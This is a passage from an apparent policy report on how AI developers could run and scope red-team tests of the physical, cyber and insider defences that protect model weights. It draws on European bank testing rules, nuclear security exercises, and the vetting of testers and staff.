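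The fourth row departs from the European rules, in which flags are objectives in a firm's computer systems. Under TIBER-EU, testers may enter a building only as a means to reach a digital flag, and only if the firm has formally consented and they stay within the law. A developer that relies on locked halls and guards as a separate layer of defence needs to know whether that layer works on its own. If all the flags were digital, the testers might find an easier way in and leave the physical defences untested.

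"Show that a complete set of weights could leave" is also too vague. The developer has to decide what would count as proof, and it will not want testers to carry its most dangerous model out of the building. The ECB's guidance lets each firm define what demonstrates a compromise and doesn't prescribe whether testers take the real asset or a substitute. Testers could prove that they had the necessary access and stop there, but that wouldn't show whether anyone would notice the copying. They could instead take a harmless file kept in the same place under the same protection, but a small file would be a poor test of a defence such as the SL5 draft's limit on how fast data can leave. The control team would need to write this choice into the scope document, because it affects what the developer can claim afterwards.

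### Who has to agree

The developer's board can consent to attacks on the developer's own office, systems and staff, but not on the data-centre operator's building, cameras and guards, which the testers would also face. The ECB recommends that firms check whether their contracts allow testing on a supplier's computer infrastructure and, if not, add such a clause to future contracts. Our invented developer would need an equivalent clause in its lease to cover doors and guards. If a separate company employs the guards or owns the building, the control team would have to find out who has authority over each. Neither the developer nor the operator can simply volunteer other tenants' equipment for an attack.

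The need for secrecy makes it harder to test a data centre run by a supplier. The European Commission's definitions allow some of the supplier's employees to serve on the control team, which knows about the test, and others to be part of the blue team, which must not. One or two senior people at the data centre would therefore know about the test, but the guards on duty would not. If the operator refuses to take part, the developer can still test its own side, but the scope document should record that nobody tested the building.

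The operator may also lease space to several AI developers. European rules allow a pooled test for financial firms that share an outside technology supplier. The authorities choose one firm to direct the test, but each firm's control team still assesses the risks itself. At least one scenario must cover the supplier's systems. According to the ECB, all participants must use the same outside testers and intelligence provider, and the group should stay small because coordination quickly becomes difficult.

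A pooled test would spare the operator from hosting a separate attack for each tenant, and it could expose a weakness that all of them share. But AI developers compete, and a single team of testers would learn how several of them protect their model weights. The developers might agree to share findings about the building and keep findings about their own networks separate. I expect that negotiating this would take longer than negotiating the attack.

 

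### When the real attacker is stronger than the testers

AI developers worry most about attacks by leading states, and no hired team has a leading state's resources. Under the European Commission's rules, an outside red team can be as small as a manager and two testers, and the attack must last at least 12 weeks, so the minimum is 36 person-weeks of work. RAND's OC4 operation, with 100 people working for a year, takes about 5,200 person-weeks, more than 140 times as many, and an OC5 operation is far larger. Many red teams are larger than the European minimum, but even a team ten times that size would do far less work in 12 weeks than an OC4 operation does in a year.

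Testers and state attackers differ in more than money and time. The ECB points out that real attackers can ignore the moral, ethical and legal limits that bind testers. It says test contracts should forbid blackmail, threats and bribery, all of which a hostile state could use against an employee. A 12-week test also can't reproduce an operation that begins years earlier at a supplier. A board told that the red team failed to reach the weights might conclude that they are safe from states, which would leave it worse informed than before the test.

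The test gives much stronger evidence when the testers succeed than when they fail. If three people reach the weights in 12 weeks, a state very probably could too, and the company has learned something important at little cost. This is a good reason to run the test, but if the testers fail, the company still does not know whether a state would succeed.

Testers can make up part of the difference with help from the defenders. The ECB allows a firm to give testers information that an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and fewer ethical constraints, and to give them access when they get stuck. The next section covers assumed access. Someone scoping the test has to guess what a state would have obtained, which is difficult because RAND's experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. If the guess is too low, the test will still make the defence look stronger than it is.

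Nevo's proposal to use government teams would narrow the gap more than anything else suggested here, but would not close it. Government testers would also have to obey the law, and they might hesitate to use their best techniques in an exercise that the defenders will study afterwards.

The NRC avoids the problem by claiming less. A successful exercise is evidence that a site can defeat the design basis threat, which the NRC does not present as the strongest attacker imaginable. An AI developer could do the same and report that it had tested against, say, a criminal gang of ten people with help from one employee. A capable team could test much of that modest claim, but the claim would leave open who is responsible for protecting the weights against a state. That question matters more for AI than for most industries because a thief can use a copied model from anywhere.

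A failed attack by a hired team can therefore be only a small part of the evidence for claims about SL4 and SL5. The scope document should list the attackers and methods that the test left out, and any public statement about the result should repeat that list in general terms.

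## One combined exercise or several linked ones

A developer that wants to test the physical, cyber and insider routes to its model weights has to decide whether one team should try all of them in a single exercise or several teams should run separate tests under a common plan. Authorities with long experience of testing mostly test these routes separately. The few exercises that have combined them took years to prepare or took place on paper.

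### How existing regimes divide the work

Until mid-2026 the NRC inspected security at American reactors under 11 procedures, with separate ones for force-on-force exercises, cybersecurity and access authorisation (deciding whom a plant can trust with access). In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff proposed replacing eight of the 11 with two broader procedures, and the commissioners agreed in April. Regional inspectors now choose at least four samples a year from eight subjects, one of which is access authorisation, so it could go a year without being inspected. Force-on-force and cybersecurity still have their own procedures. The staff aimed to cut inspection hours by about half and did not propose testing the disciplines together.

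The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) describes force-on-force exercises as evaluating a plant's "entire security posture at one time". That seems overstated, because the agency's public accounts of the exercises mention guards, mock attackers and simulated weapons, but no attack on the plant's computers. The detailed procedure is not public, so it might include one.

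Cybersecurity inspectors mostly review a plant's defences and do not attack them. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026), inspectors send the first of several document requests 120 days before they arrive, then spend a week on site touring the plant and interviewing staff. Some plants run their own performance tests, which inspectors can also review under the NRC's *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10 Cybersecurity* (2026). A plant could therefore do well in both inspections without anyone checking how its guards would cope if a computer attack had weakened their alarms.

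The US Department of Energy has come closer to joint testing, although sharing an office or a site visit does not amount to a joint attack. In *Director's Perspective*, a web page archived in 2009, the department's cyber assessors explained that they did much of their work during physical security inspections, partly to spare sites repeated visits and partly because the subjects overlap. By 2017, one office ran network penetration tests and also managed the mock attackers. The department has since split those jobs. According to its *Fiscal Year 2025 Year-End Report* (2025), one office issued 21 reports that year on physical security and related safeguards, and another issued 18 on cybersecurity. The two offices still help each other. For example, the cyber office drew on its colleagues' experience when it first assessed a counter-drone system, which is a physical defence that runs on software.

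TIBER-EU tests both computers and people, since testers may deceive staff to reach a digital target. Physical entry is optional. An annex to an older edition, *TIBER-EU requirements*, let each country's version of the framework allow it. The 2025 edition also lets a bank complete the test without anyone attempting physical entry.

### Exercises that joined the disciplines

Nuclear specialists call an operation that combines physical and cyber methods a "blended attack". In a presentation for the US Department of Energy (2015), Sandia National Laboratories defined it as the use of cyber and information attacks to support a physical attack by outsiders or insiders. For model weights, a physical intrusion could instead support the theft of a digital file.

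In May 2023 Canadian and American organisations held a live combined exercise. The final report, *Canada-US Blended Cyber-Physical Security Exercise*, calls it the first of its kind and the result of years of system development and planning. The organisers wanted to know how cyberattacks support theft or sabotage at a nuclear site, what an effective combined response involves and how to evaluate one. If nuclear specialists were still asking such basic questions in 2023, an AI developer probably can't buy a mature version of the exercise today.

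Tabletop exercises are cheaper. Experts talk through an attack using a plan or model of the site, without touching the real defences. Sandia National Laboratories' *Cyber Physical Tabletop Exercise for Small Modular Reactor Facilities* (2026) describes one developed with Idaho National Laboratory for an imaginary small reactor. The exercise covered only one kind of blended attack, in which a cyberattack on the site's physical protection system helps intruders cause a release of radiation. The laboratories wanted to give reactor companies a method they could use themselves.

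In a separate presentation, Sandia National Laboratories (2026) reported running a series of scenarios against three reactor designs. It called physical tabletop exercises mature and cyber ones "novel and evolving", and said combined attacks are not well understood.

A tabletop exercise can include violence and bribery, which a live test has to leave out. But its results depend on what the participants believe would happen, so it is useful for finding combinations of attacks worth testing but provides weak evidence that a defence works.

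### Why separate passes can mislead

Suppose a developer keeps its weights behind a locked hall, a login and a check on data leaving the network. Separate teams test the three barriers and estimate that each fails against one attack in ten. (These numbers are invented, and real tests could rarely produce such tidy ones.) If the failures are independent, so that getting past one barrier makes the others no easier, the chance that all three fail is

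1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000.

Now suppose that in 5% of attacks the attacker has the help of one administrator, whose access opens the hall, grants the login and approves the transfer. All three barriers then fail together. In the other 95% of attacks they fail independently, as before. The chance of losing the weights becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095,

or about 5.1%. This is some 50 times the figure that the separate tests implied, even though each team measured its own barrier correctly against an attacker without the administrator's help.

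If the teams' figures of one in ten already included attacks with the administrator's help, the barriers would have to be stronger against everyone else, but the joint figure would still be about 5.0%.

Strengthening the barriers would not help much either. If the developer halved the ordinary failure rate of each one, from 10% to 5%, the chance of losing the weights would fall only from 5.10% to 5.01%. Dividing the administrator's powers among people who cannot act for one another would reduce the risk far more. Even a rare shared weakness matters when everything else is strong. If the administrator helped in only one attack in 1,000, the original risk would roughly double.

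This is a reason to look for whatever the barriers have in common, not necessarily to run one big combined exercise. If each combined exercise were a random draw from these attacks, the developer would need 58 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing the weights lost at least once. A competent red team would instead look for someone like the administrator, and teams running separate tests can do the same if they share their findings. If the building team and the network team both report that the same person could have let them through, anyone who reads both reports will see the problem, but perhaps nobody will if the reports go to different managers.

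Barriers that share an all-powerful administrator would also fail RAND's test for independent layers.

### The case against a single grand exercise

A mock armed assault is hard to combine with a test that depends on surprise. In a force-on-force exercise, the guards taking part know that the attack is simulated, and the NRC requires the plant to keep its normal security force on duty, outside the exercise, to protect the site. TIBER-EU tests, by contrast, depend on secrecy. A developer that wanted a mock armed assault and a covert network attack in one exercise would have to either warn its defenders, which would spoil the network test, or surprise its guards, which could get someone killed. Having the testers enter by stealth or deception avoids part of this conflict, but then the exercise doesn't test the facility's defenses against armed attackers.

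The timetables don't match either. NRC staff allow three and a half days to evaluate the force-on-force exercises in an inspection, whereas a TIBER-EU attack lasts at least 12 weeks. The organizers of a combined exercise would have to keep the mock assault team waiting while the network testers looked for a way in, or give the testers access on the day of the mock assault.

Large exercises also take a lot of staff time, so there are few of them. Under the NRC's old programme, a force-on-force inspection took a nominal 393 inspector-hours, compared with 70 for cybersecurity and 24 for access authorisation. NRC staff wanted each force-on-force inspection to include two exercises. They argued that a single exercise might end quickly, leave most of the guards with little to do or test only a narrow line of attack, and that time-outs and other artificial features would have more influence on the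 result. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners nevertheless kept to one exercise, alongside a separate inspection of an exercise that the plant runs itself.

A single exercise is a small sample of how a guard force performs, and an even smaller sample of how guards, networks and staff perform together. If a receptionist stops the attackers on the first morning, the exercise will produce no evidence about the network.

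The amount a single exercise can contain may also be limited. NRC staff plan to evaluate an industry-developed scoring method that would cap the number of attacker characteristics in a scenario, so that private guards face a hard but reasonable attack. Under such a cap, a planner who added an insider and a cyberattack to an armed assault might have to remove something else.

The testers' success can be hard to interpret too. If they reach the weights by making a misleading phone call, walking through an open door and logging in at an unattended computer, then better training, a better door or an automatic screen lock might each have stopped them. But the exercise gives little idea of how well any of these would work against the next attacker. In 2009 the US Department of Energy gave a similar reason for running two kinds of cyber assessment. Announced inspections gave "a more complete picture"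 of a site's vulnerabilities, while unannounced red teams found weak links and showed whether staff detected and reported an attack.

A combined live exercise is still the best way to learn whether the defenders work together. A guard may find a door open at night, and an analyst may see an odd login an hour later. Separate tests can show whether each of them raises an alarm, but not whether anyone would connect the two events.

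### Leg-ups and assumed access

European financial supervisors have published a compromise that allows a single attack to run from beginning to end even if a strong defence blocks it early. If a defence stops the testers, or time runs short, the control team can give them a "leg-up" to the next stage, usually a device, information about the target, or access to a system or network.

The ECB expects firms to plan this help in advance. The control team starts planning once it has the scenarios, with advice from the testers on what they might need. The test plan lists the possible leg-ups for each line of attack, with deadlines. The control team prepares them early so that it can hand over an account, for example, without delay or alerting the blue team. If the testers miss a deadline, they get the help and move on. They may also need help that nobody foresaw. Both the control team and the test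 manager must approve every leg-up, and the testers' final report lists all those they received.

The ECB does not allow the control team to give testers direct access to a flag or switch off security controls for them, since either would remove the defence the test is meant to examine.

If the blue team catches the testers so clearly that they can't continue as before, the control team can propose a way to carry on in secret, subject to the test manager's approval. As a last resort, the exercise can continue as limited purple teaming, in which testers and defenders work together openly. Time spent this way counts towards the 12 weeks.

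With assumed access, the testers have the help from the start. The US Department of Energy's *Assessment Process Guide* (2025) allows cyber assessors to use a computer and login that the site provides, so that they appear on the network as an authorised user. The assessors then use the results in judging how well the site detects insiders. Nobody spends weeks trying to obtain an account that a real employee would already have. (A later section covers the rules for simulating insiders.)

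The developer with the leased data centre from the previous section might run a 12-week test like this one.

| Weeks | What happens | Help given | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | The testers fail to enter the machine hall | At the deadline, the access of an ordinary maintenance worker | The entrance stopped this team for four weeks |
| 5 to 8 | From the hall, they reach the internal network and nobody notices | None | Someone with a maintenance worker's access could do the same |
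| 9 to 12 | The network defenders detect them before they reach the weights | None | The defenders can detect this team when it comes from this direction |

Without the leg-up, the test would have ended in the fifth week or continued at the entrance, and the developer would not have found the weakness between the hall and the network. It would be wrong to tell the board that outsiders broke into the network, because the control team let them into the hall. But the finding still matters, because maintenance workers enter the hall every week and one of them might be dishonest.

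When testers are given a leg-up, meaning access they did not gain themselves, their later results are evidence of what an attacker could do with that access, but not of how likely an attacker is to get it. A developer that claims its layers of security are independent needs this kind of result, because it is claiming that the inner layers hold after the outer ones have failed.

Leg-ups can also hide the shared weakness from the earlier example. In that example, the hall fails 14.5% of the time when attacks with the administrator's help are counted. An attacker who gets into the hall also gets past the login 41% of the time, and one who passes both gets the data out 86% of the time, because most attackers who come that far have the administrator's help. Testers who receive an ordinary employee's access as a leg-up do not have that help, so they would find that the check on outgoing data fails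 one time in ten. A developer that multiplied the results of the three stages would again get one in 1,000.

The control team therefore has to ask how a real attacker would have reached that point and what else the attacker would have gained on the way. If the most likely way past the login is through an administrator, the leg-up should resemble an administrator's access. The ECB's limits complicate this, because an administrator may be able to switch off a control. The developer would have to decide before the test whether lending testers such an account amounts to switching off the control for them. If so, it should at least examine that route in a tabletop exercise.

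### How to choose

A developer can begin by listing the people, accounts and suppliers that more than one barrier depends on. If several barriers share an administrator, guard company or badge system, the developer should test what someone with that access could reach, whichever departments the route crosses. This may take only a small team and a few days, and it directly addresses the problem of calculating risk as if the barriers were independent.

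If nobody has tested one of the disciplines, it makes sense to test that one alone first. A combined team would probably find a weakness there quickly and use it, and the developer would have paid for an elaborate exercise to learn what it could have learned from a basic penetration test.

A live exercise across disciplines is worthwhile when the developer wants to know whether guards, network defenders and managers will share what they see. It can be limited to one scenario with one or two points where departments must pass information to each other. If the scenario needs simulated violence or could stop a service that customers rely on, a tabletop exercise or an announced drill is a better choice, even though it provides weaker evidence.

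The ECB treats three years as the normal interval between TIBER-EU tests because they are expensive. A developer that can afford only one large test in that time should plan it in stages, with leg-ups, so that it learns something about the inner defences even if the outer ones hold.

For most developers, these considerations favour a linked series. One control team would oversee all the tests, and each test would start from access that an earlier one had obtained or that a real attacker could plausibly have. The teams would record every person, account and supplier that helped or could have helped them. One person with the authority to change how the company assigns access should read all the records together.

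## Choosing and vetting the testers

In a linked series of tests, a few people know about the attacks in advance, and the testers who carry them out may learn how to steal the weights. A developer has to judge whether the testers are skilled enough to imitate a serious thief and whether it can trust them afterwards. European financial supervisors have published detailed rules on testers' skill and some useful ones on trust.

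### Who does what in a TIBER-EU test

A covert test can do damage through the defenders' reaction. If they notice the testers, they might call the police or shut down a payment system to stop them. The ECB therefore wants members of the control team, who know about the test, at the top of the chain through which staff report security incidents, so that they can quietly stop such steps. The firm's board appoints the control team's lead, who manages the test from day to day, but the board remains accountable for it.

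Control team members work for the firm, and some may have designed the defences the testers will attack, so they have reasons to prefer an easy test. The supervising authority's test manager is there to prevent the test from being made too easy. Test managers are independent of the control team and can speak to the testers directly instead of relying on the firm's account. Each has at least one alternate.

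A separate threat intelligence provider proposes the scenarios, so the red team can't just choose the attacks it already does well. One company may supply both services, but only if it uses separate staff for each, and the testers must not unduly influence the intelligence report before they receive it. The red team then turns the scenarios into a plan, carries it out and reports at least weekly to the control team and the test manager. The blue team is not told about the test because, as the European Commission points out, staff who know about a test are more alert than usual.

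The firm and the authority share control of the test.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins the control team | The team's lead | The authority must approve the members and any changes |
| Which outside companies to hire | The control team | The authority can stop the firm from signing with one that does not qualify |
| How to carry out the attack | The red team | The control team and the authority must both approve the plan |
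| Whether to halt the attack because of possible damage | The control team | Nobody; the team can act at once |
| Whether the test counts | The authority | The test manager advises |

If the control team's lead and the test manager can't agree on something crucial, each can take it to a superior, such as the firm's chief risk officer or the head of the authority's testing team. The test manager's main sanction is to declare the test invalid, for example because of foul play, gross negligence or a breach of secrecy. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* adds a step for "significant" banks, which the ECB supervises itself. The test manager first warns the control team's lead and, if nothing changes, tells the ECB's testing team, which can end the test and order a new one. A bank whose test loses recognition may continue it to learn from the results, but the test no longer meets the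 legal requirement.

Britain has run a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014, in which regulators play a larger part. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a firm's supervisors belong to the regulator's team and use the results to judge the firm's security. The European Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise the same firm during a test. Firms may be more candid under the European arrangement, but their supervisors learn less first-hand.

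None of the AI laws described earlier provides for a test manager, so an AI developer that copied TIBER-EU today would have a control team that nobody outside the company could overrule.

### Minimum qualifications

The European Commission sets minimum qualifications for outside testers and intelligence providers, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) explains how to check them.

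| Requirement | Threat intelligence provider | External red team |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest team | A manager and one other person | A manager and two testers |
| Manager's experience | 5 years in threat intelligence | 5 years in penetration testing and red teaming |
| Experience of each other member | 2 years in threat intelligence | 2 years in penetration testing and red teaming |
| The team's combined record | 3 earlier assignments | 5 earlier assignments |
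| References from the company | 3 | 5 |

Both companies must also provide detailed CVs and copies of certificates, and carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

This is a low standard for a test of AI weights. Three people with nine years of experience between them could meet it, and one manager's five past assignments could apparently serve as the whole team's record. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for testers with a record against foreign intelligence services. The Commission's list of skills includes physical penetration and social engineering but sets no minimum experience in either, so a team that had spent nearly all its time attacking networks might qualify. An AI developer that wants its buildings and staff tested should ask for separate references for that work.

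In exceptional circumstances, a firm may hire a testing company that doesn't meet the requirements if it takes and records steps to offset the risk, though the authority can still refuse. The red team can also consult specialists, such as a programmer who knows an unusual system. These specialists need only pass a background check, as long as they take no direct part in the test. AI developers would probably need both exceptions more often than banks do, because few people have experience attacking AI data centres.

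The ECB advises firms not to rely on certificates alone. Some exams have candidates do technical tasks in a laboratory, while others use multiple-choice questions with answers that are easy to find online. Some certificates never expire. The ECB declines to recommend particular certificates and tells firms to talk to the testers to find out what they know.

AI developers do not appear to have published comparable minimum qualifications for the people who test the security of their weights.

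### What accreditation adds

A firm that hires an accredited company can leave part of this checking to the accrediting body. CREST, a membership body for security companies, says on its website that it sets requirements for members' operating procedures, staff security, data security and approach to testing. CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards* lists nine standards for particular services, including one for threat-led penetration testing but none devoted to physical entry. A company can gain accreditation without any CREST-qualified testers, because CREST also accepts other evidence of testers' skills and experience.

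The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* sets stricter rules. Testing companies must belong to CREST, pass the Bank's own accreditation and employ people who hold specified CREST certificates, one for managing simulated attacks and another for carrying them out. These people must sign off all major activities and reports, so that a named individual answers for the work. Testers must also tell the regulator if they suspect that the firm being tested has left weak systems out of the scope, warned its defenders or pressed for a favourable report. The firm, in turn, must report any manipulation by the testers to CREST.

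The US Defense Department certifies whole teams. Under its *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), the National Security Agency (NSA) evaluates how well a team can imitate attackers and whether it can do so with minimal risk to the department's networks. US Cyber Command then decides whether to accredit the team. The NSA reviews the standards at least once a year, and teams must provide evidence about their tools on request.

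Certification takes a lot of work and doesn't guarantee quality. The Coast Guard approved its first red team in 2021. The officer in charge began preparing for certification almost immediately and called it "a huge hill to climb". In 2012 the DoD Office of Inspector General found fault with the certification process, and the department's 2024 rules are partly a response to a later audit.

The American method comes closest to what an AI developer needs, because the NSA considers both the team's skill and the danger the team itself poses. But only the Coast Guard and organisations within the Defense Department can apply, and the certification covers cyber operations, not break-ins at buildings. A private developer could instead start from CREST's public register of CBEST-accredited companies and do its own checks on their physical and insider work.

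### Internal or external testers

A developer's own security staff need less time than outside testers to learn its systems. Some already have sensitive access, so fewer new people would find out how to reach the weights. But they share the organisation's habits, and someone who walks past a propped-open door every morning may have stopped seeing it as a weakness.

Internal testers also know what the defenders can detect, which most real attackers would have to find out. The ECB adds that internal testers may be less open about what they did. It strongly encourages firms to use external testers, who bring a fresh view and often have more resources and more current skills.

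TIBER-EU allows internal testers only in exceptional circumstances, with the test manager's approval and under several limits:

- The team must have a lead and at least two other members, all of whom the firm, or an IT company in the same group, has employed for the previous 12 months. The rules give no reason for this period. It presumably stops a firm from putting outside testers on the payroll for a few weeks and calling them staff.
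- Nobody on the team may belong to the group that would respond to an incident.
- A firm that has used internal testers for two tests in a row must use external ones for the next. A mixed team counts as internal, although the ECB recommends adding an experienced outside manager anyway.
- Significant banks may not use internal testers at all.

The firm must also disclose its use of internal testers, and the authority notes this in the certificate it issues at the end. The threat intelligence provider is always external, so even an internal test starts from an independent view of the likely attackers.

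At TIBER-EU's normal interval of three years, a firm could follow an external test with two internal ones and go nine years before outsiders tested it again. That is longer than Anthropic, founded in 2021, has existed. An AI developer would do better to use internal testers for frequent, narrow jobs, such as checking that a repaired door or login now works, and outsiders for every long covert test. RAND's SL3 benchmark supports this approach, since it includes both continuous penetration testing and an elite outside red team.

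### The red team as a security risk

Testers are also insiders, because a successful red team knows at least one working route to the weights. Its report describes that route, and its laptops may hold passwords collected during the test. The first risk the Commission lists for the control team to consider is access to sensitive information by outside testers and intelligence providers. This risk is worse for an AI developer than for most banks, because the developer cannot get a leaked model back.

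The testing company is also a target. A foreign intelligence service might find it easier to steal a report from a small testing company than to attack the developer, especially if the company had tested several developers. The ECB says contracts should hold testers to security standards at least as strict as the tested firm's. Few testing companies could meet that requirement if the developer were aiming for SL4. The developer could instead keep all the test records on its own premises, but would have to hide them from the blue team, which may well run the systems that store them.

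**Background checks.** The ECB expects testing companies to check people's backgrounds before hiring them, within national law, and expects intelligence providers to screen staff for criminal records. The testing company does the checking, so the developer has to ask for proof or take its word. A clean criminal record is also weak evidence that no foreign state is paying or threatening someone. A developer should vet testers at least as thoroughly as employees who could reach the same systems. (The next section covers the SL5 draft's vetting tiers for staff.)

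**Need-to-know.** Under the Commission's rules, only the control team, the board, the testers, the intelligence provider and the authority may know about a test. The ECB recommends that the firm use a code name for itself even when asking for quotations, because the security industry is small and someone at the testing company may know someone on the blue team. The Bank of England tells firms to remove personal information and technical details, such as system names, from reports before sending them to the regulator.

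A developer running a linked series could go further by hiring different companies to test the building and the network, and showing neither the other's report. The person who reads all the reports together, as the previous section recommended, should then be an employee of the developer. However, testers who see only part of a route may miss a weakness that depends on the whole. When the tests are combined, some testers have to see everything, which is another reason to run few combined exercises.

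At the end of a test, the testers must securely delete the passwords and keys they obtained and tell the firm which accounts they compromised. They will still remember the weaknesses they found, so the best protection is for the developer to fix those weaknesses quickly, which makes that knowledge much less useful.

The ECB also highly recommends changing providers for every test to get a fresh view. For model weights, the drawback is that more people learn about the defences. The smallest permitted teams add up to five outsiders per test, so four tests with new providers each time would involve 20 people. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking or misusing what they learned (an invented figure), the chance of at least one doing so would be about 2%, compared with 0.5% if the same five people did all four tests. However, those five would know far more by the end. Changing providers is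 reasonable for a developer that fixes weaknesses promptly, but riskier for one with many unrepaired findings, because each new team would learn about weaknesses that can still be exploited.

A company that helped build or run a firm's defences has a conflict of interest as a tester, because it would be judging its own work. The ECB bars testing providers whose current or past services to the firm or its suppliers could unduly influence their judgement. The firm may hire a former supplier if both can show that the conflict has ended, but the test manager can object.

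This definition leaves out some conflicts that matter in AI, such as a testing company working for a rival developer or owning shares in one. The ECB says that testers should not use what they learn for other clients, but this is hard to enforce when the same three people test two competing companies in one year. A developer could ask testers to declare their AI clients and investments and to stay away from its closest rivals for an agreed period. If the testers use AI agents (covered in a later section), the developer should also find out who runs the underlying model and what that company can see.

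### Government testers and cleared contractors

Nevo's case for government teams, described earlier, rests on skill. Trust and vetting add further arguments on both sides.

The United States has a partial precedent for government testers at private companies. The Department of Defense's *DoD Cybersecurity Activities Performed for Cloud Service Offerings* (2025) directs the department's components to ensure that every contract for cloud services includes independent, realistic cyber testing by a certified department red team. The cloud company accepts the testers as a condition of the sale. This requirement applies to services the department buys, and the department's general rules for red teams cover only its own networks. An AI developer without such a contract would have to invite the testers in, and the government might need new legal authority to send them.

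Government testers would know real attackers well, since the Defense Intelligence Agency prepares profiles of hostile states and other threats for the department's red teams. They also wouldn't have rival developers as clients.

But the Department of Defense has few accredited red teams. It had ten in September 2019, according to its Office of Inspector General. It now has a process for ranking requests and collects annual reports of those that no team could meet, which suggests that demand still exceeds supply. Under its rules, findings also go to Cyber Command, the NSA and several other offices. That makes sense for a military network, where many commanders share the risk, but for model weights it would give many people a description of the route to the weights.

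The government's own interests are a harder problem. It may be the developer's customer, regulator or opponent in court, and it might want the model for itself, so a developer could reasonably hesitate to show it how to take the model. Foreign customers might worry about this too. If the government's testers used classified techniques, the developer's engineers might not be allowed to learn exactly what they needed to fix.

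Cleared contractors are private employees whom the government has vetted for access to classified information. The Defense Department's own red teams may include contractors. A developer could hire cleared contractors under an ordinary contract, choose some with experience of physical entry and keep control of the findings. However, a clearance is not evidence that someone is a good attacker. It also does not automatically entitle the holder to receive classified intelligence for a private job, so a cleared contractor may know no more about a hostile state's methods than any other commercial tester. Contractors may also depend on government agencies or rival developers for most of their income.

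No AI developer appears to have published an arrangement of either kind for testing the security of its weights. For a claim to SL3, whose attackers are criminal gangs and single insiders, a commercial team with stricter vetting than banks use is probably enough, though clearances would also help. A claim to SL4 or SL5 needs evidence about state techniques that only a government team is likely to supply. The developer would have to accept some of the drawbacks of using one or make a smaller claim.

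A government could also help without carrying out the test attacks itself. Under the European Commission's rules, an authority can stop a firm from hiring testers who fail to meet additional requirements in national security law. A similar power over AI testing would let a government vet commercial teams while the developer kept the findings.

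## Testing insider defences without harming staff

Outside testers handle a developer's secrets for a few months, but some employees have access to model weights for years. A developer can test what would happen if one of these employees were dishonest, but it would be wrong to tempt staff to find out who is. Nuclear regulators have thought about dishonest insiders for longer than anyone in AI.

### Four kinds of insider

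The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises governments on protecting nuclear sites. Its *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) traces an insider's advantage to access, authority and knowledge, any one of which may be enough. For example, a headquarters manager with little access to the plant might have the authority to issue a false delivery order. Insiders can hold any position, and the IAEA also counts suppliers, contractors, emergency workers and government inspectors as insiders.

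The first two columns of this table follow the IAEA's categories. The third applies them to tests at an AI developer.

| Insider | What the person does | What a test can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unwitting | Helps an attacker without knowing it, for instance by clicking on a link in a disguised email | How many staff fall for the trick, and how far an attacker could get afterwards |
| Passive | Knowingly gives an attacker information, but does nothing else | How much sensitive information one person can reach |
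| Active, non-violent | Uses stealth or deceit to steal something or to help others steal it | Whether colleagues or monitoring systems notice, and how soon |
| Active, violent | Does the same, but will also use force | Whether guards respond in time, in an announced drill |

The IAEA expects passive and non-violent insiders to stop once they are likely to be identified. This makes sense for someone who removes nuclear material a little at a time, but it is less reassuring for model weights, because stopping doesn't help once an employee has sent a copy abroad. A test should therefore compare how long defenders take to identify the insider with how long the insider takes to finish copying.

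The IAEA's recommended measures include background checks, strict limits on who can enter which areas, and cancelling access when staff leave. It also recommends "good working conditions, rewards and recognition", because loyal staff are part of the defence. Physical barriers do little to slow an insider with a valid login, so for computers the IAEA puts more weight on prevention, and the most on detection and response.

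Operators try to prevent any one person from completing a theft alone by dividing up areas, duties, working hours and information. For the most sensitive material, they can also use a two-person rule, under which two authorised people must be able to see each other and the material. Both need enough technical knowledge to recognise when the other is doing something wrong. The IAEA warns that long friendship can make a pair complacent and advises managers to rotate partners where they can.

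### Five tiers of trust at an AI company

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues adapt these ideas to AI developers by giving every job a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Everyone would complete a long disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form, but the company could check it only against sources lawfully open to private employers. At the top two levels, the company would also interview the person and their referees. It would repeat the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Monitoring would vary much more between levels, from periodic checks of criminal records and accounts to close observation of what custodians do in restricted systems.

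A "Red Zone" is an area where the company may process or store its protected information. SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort, but everyone else, including SenL-4 staff, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit. Two authorised people must be there at all times. Critical operations on the weights also need approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. Thiergart and colleagues want technology to enforce this, for example by splitting a cryptographic secret so that neither person can act alone.

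They describe the five tiers as the strongest feasible private version of government clearances, but doubt that private vetting is good enough against a leading state. That doubt is one of their reasons for requiring two people.

A rough calculation shows how much a second person could help. Suppose a developer has 20 custodians, and each has an independent 1% chance of working for an attacker. (Nobody knows the true figure.) The chance that at least one of the 20 is disloyal is

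1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%.

The chance that at least two are disloyal is

1 − 0.99^20 − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99^19 ≈ 1.7%.

The developer would face the 18% risk if any one custodian could take the weights. If taking them required two custodians, the risk would be about a tenth of that, and lower still if the two disloyal custodians never work together or don't know about each other.

With ten permanent pairs, the chance that both members of some pair are disloyal is only about 0.1%, whereas rotation will eventually bring any two disloyal custodians together. But that figure assumes that partners' loyalties are independent, and one permanent partner might recruit the other. Permanent partners may also stop checking each other. The IAEA's advice to rotate still seems right to me, although the calculation leaves out too much to prove it.

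### What a volunteer can help to test

The IAEA suggests pairing each target with a defined type of insider, working out what that person would have to do, and running performance tests to see whether the defences would detect it. An AI developer could ask an employee to volunteer to play a dishonest colleague. The control team and the volunteer agree in advance on the actions and the stopping point, and the target is a harmless substitute for the weights. Other colleagues don't know about the exercise. The US Department of Energy's assessors already do something similar on computers, using a login that the site provides.

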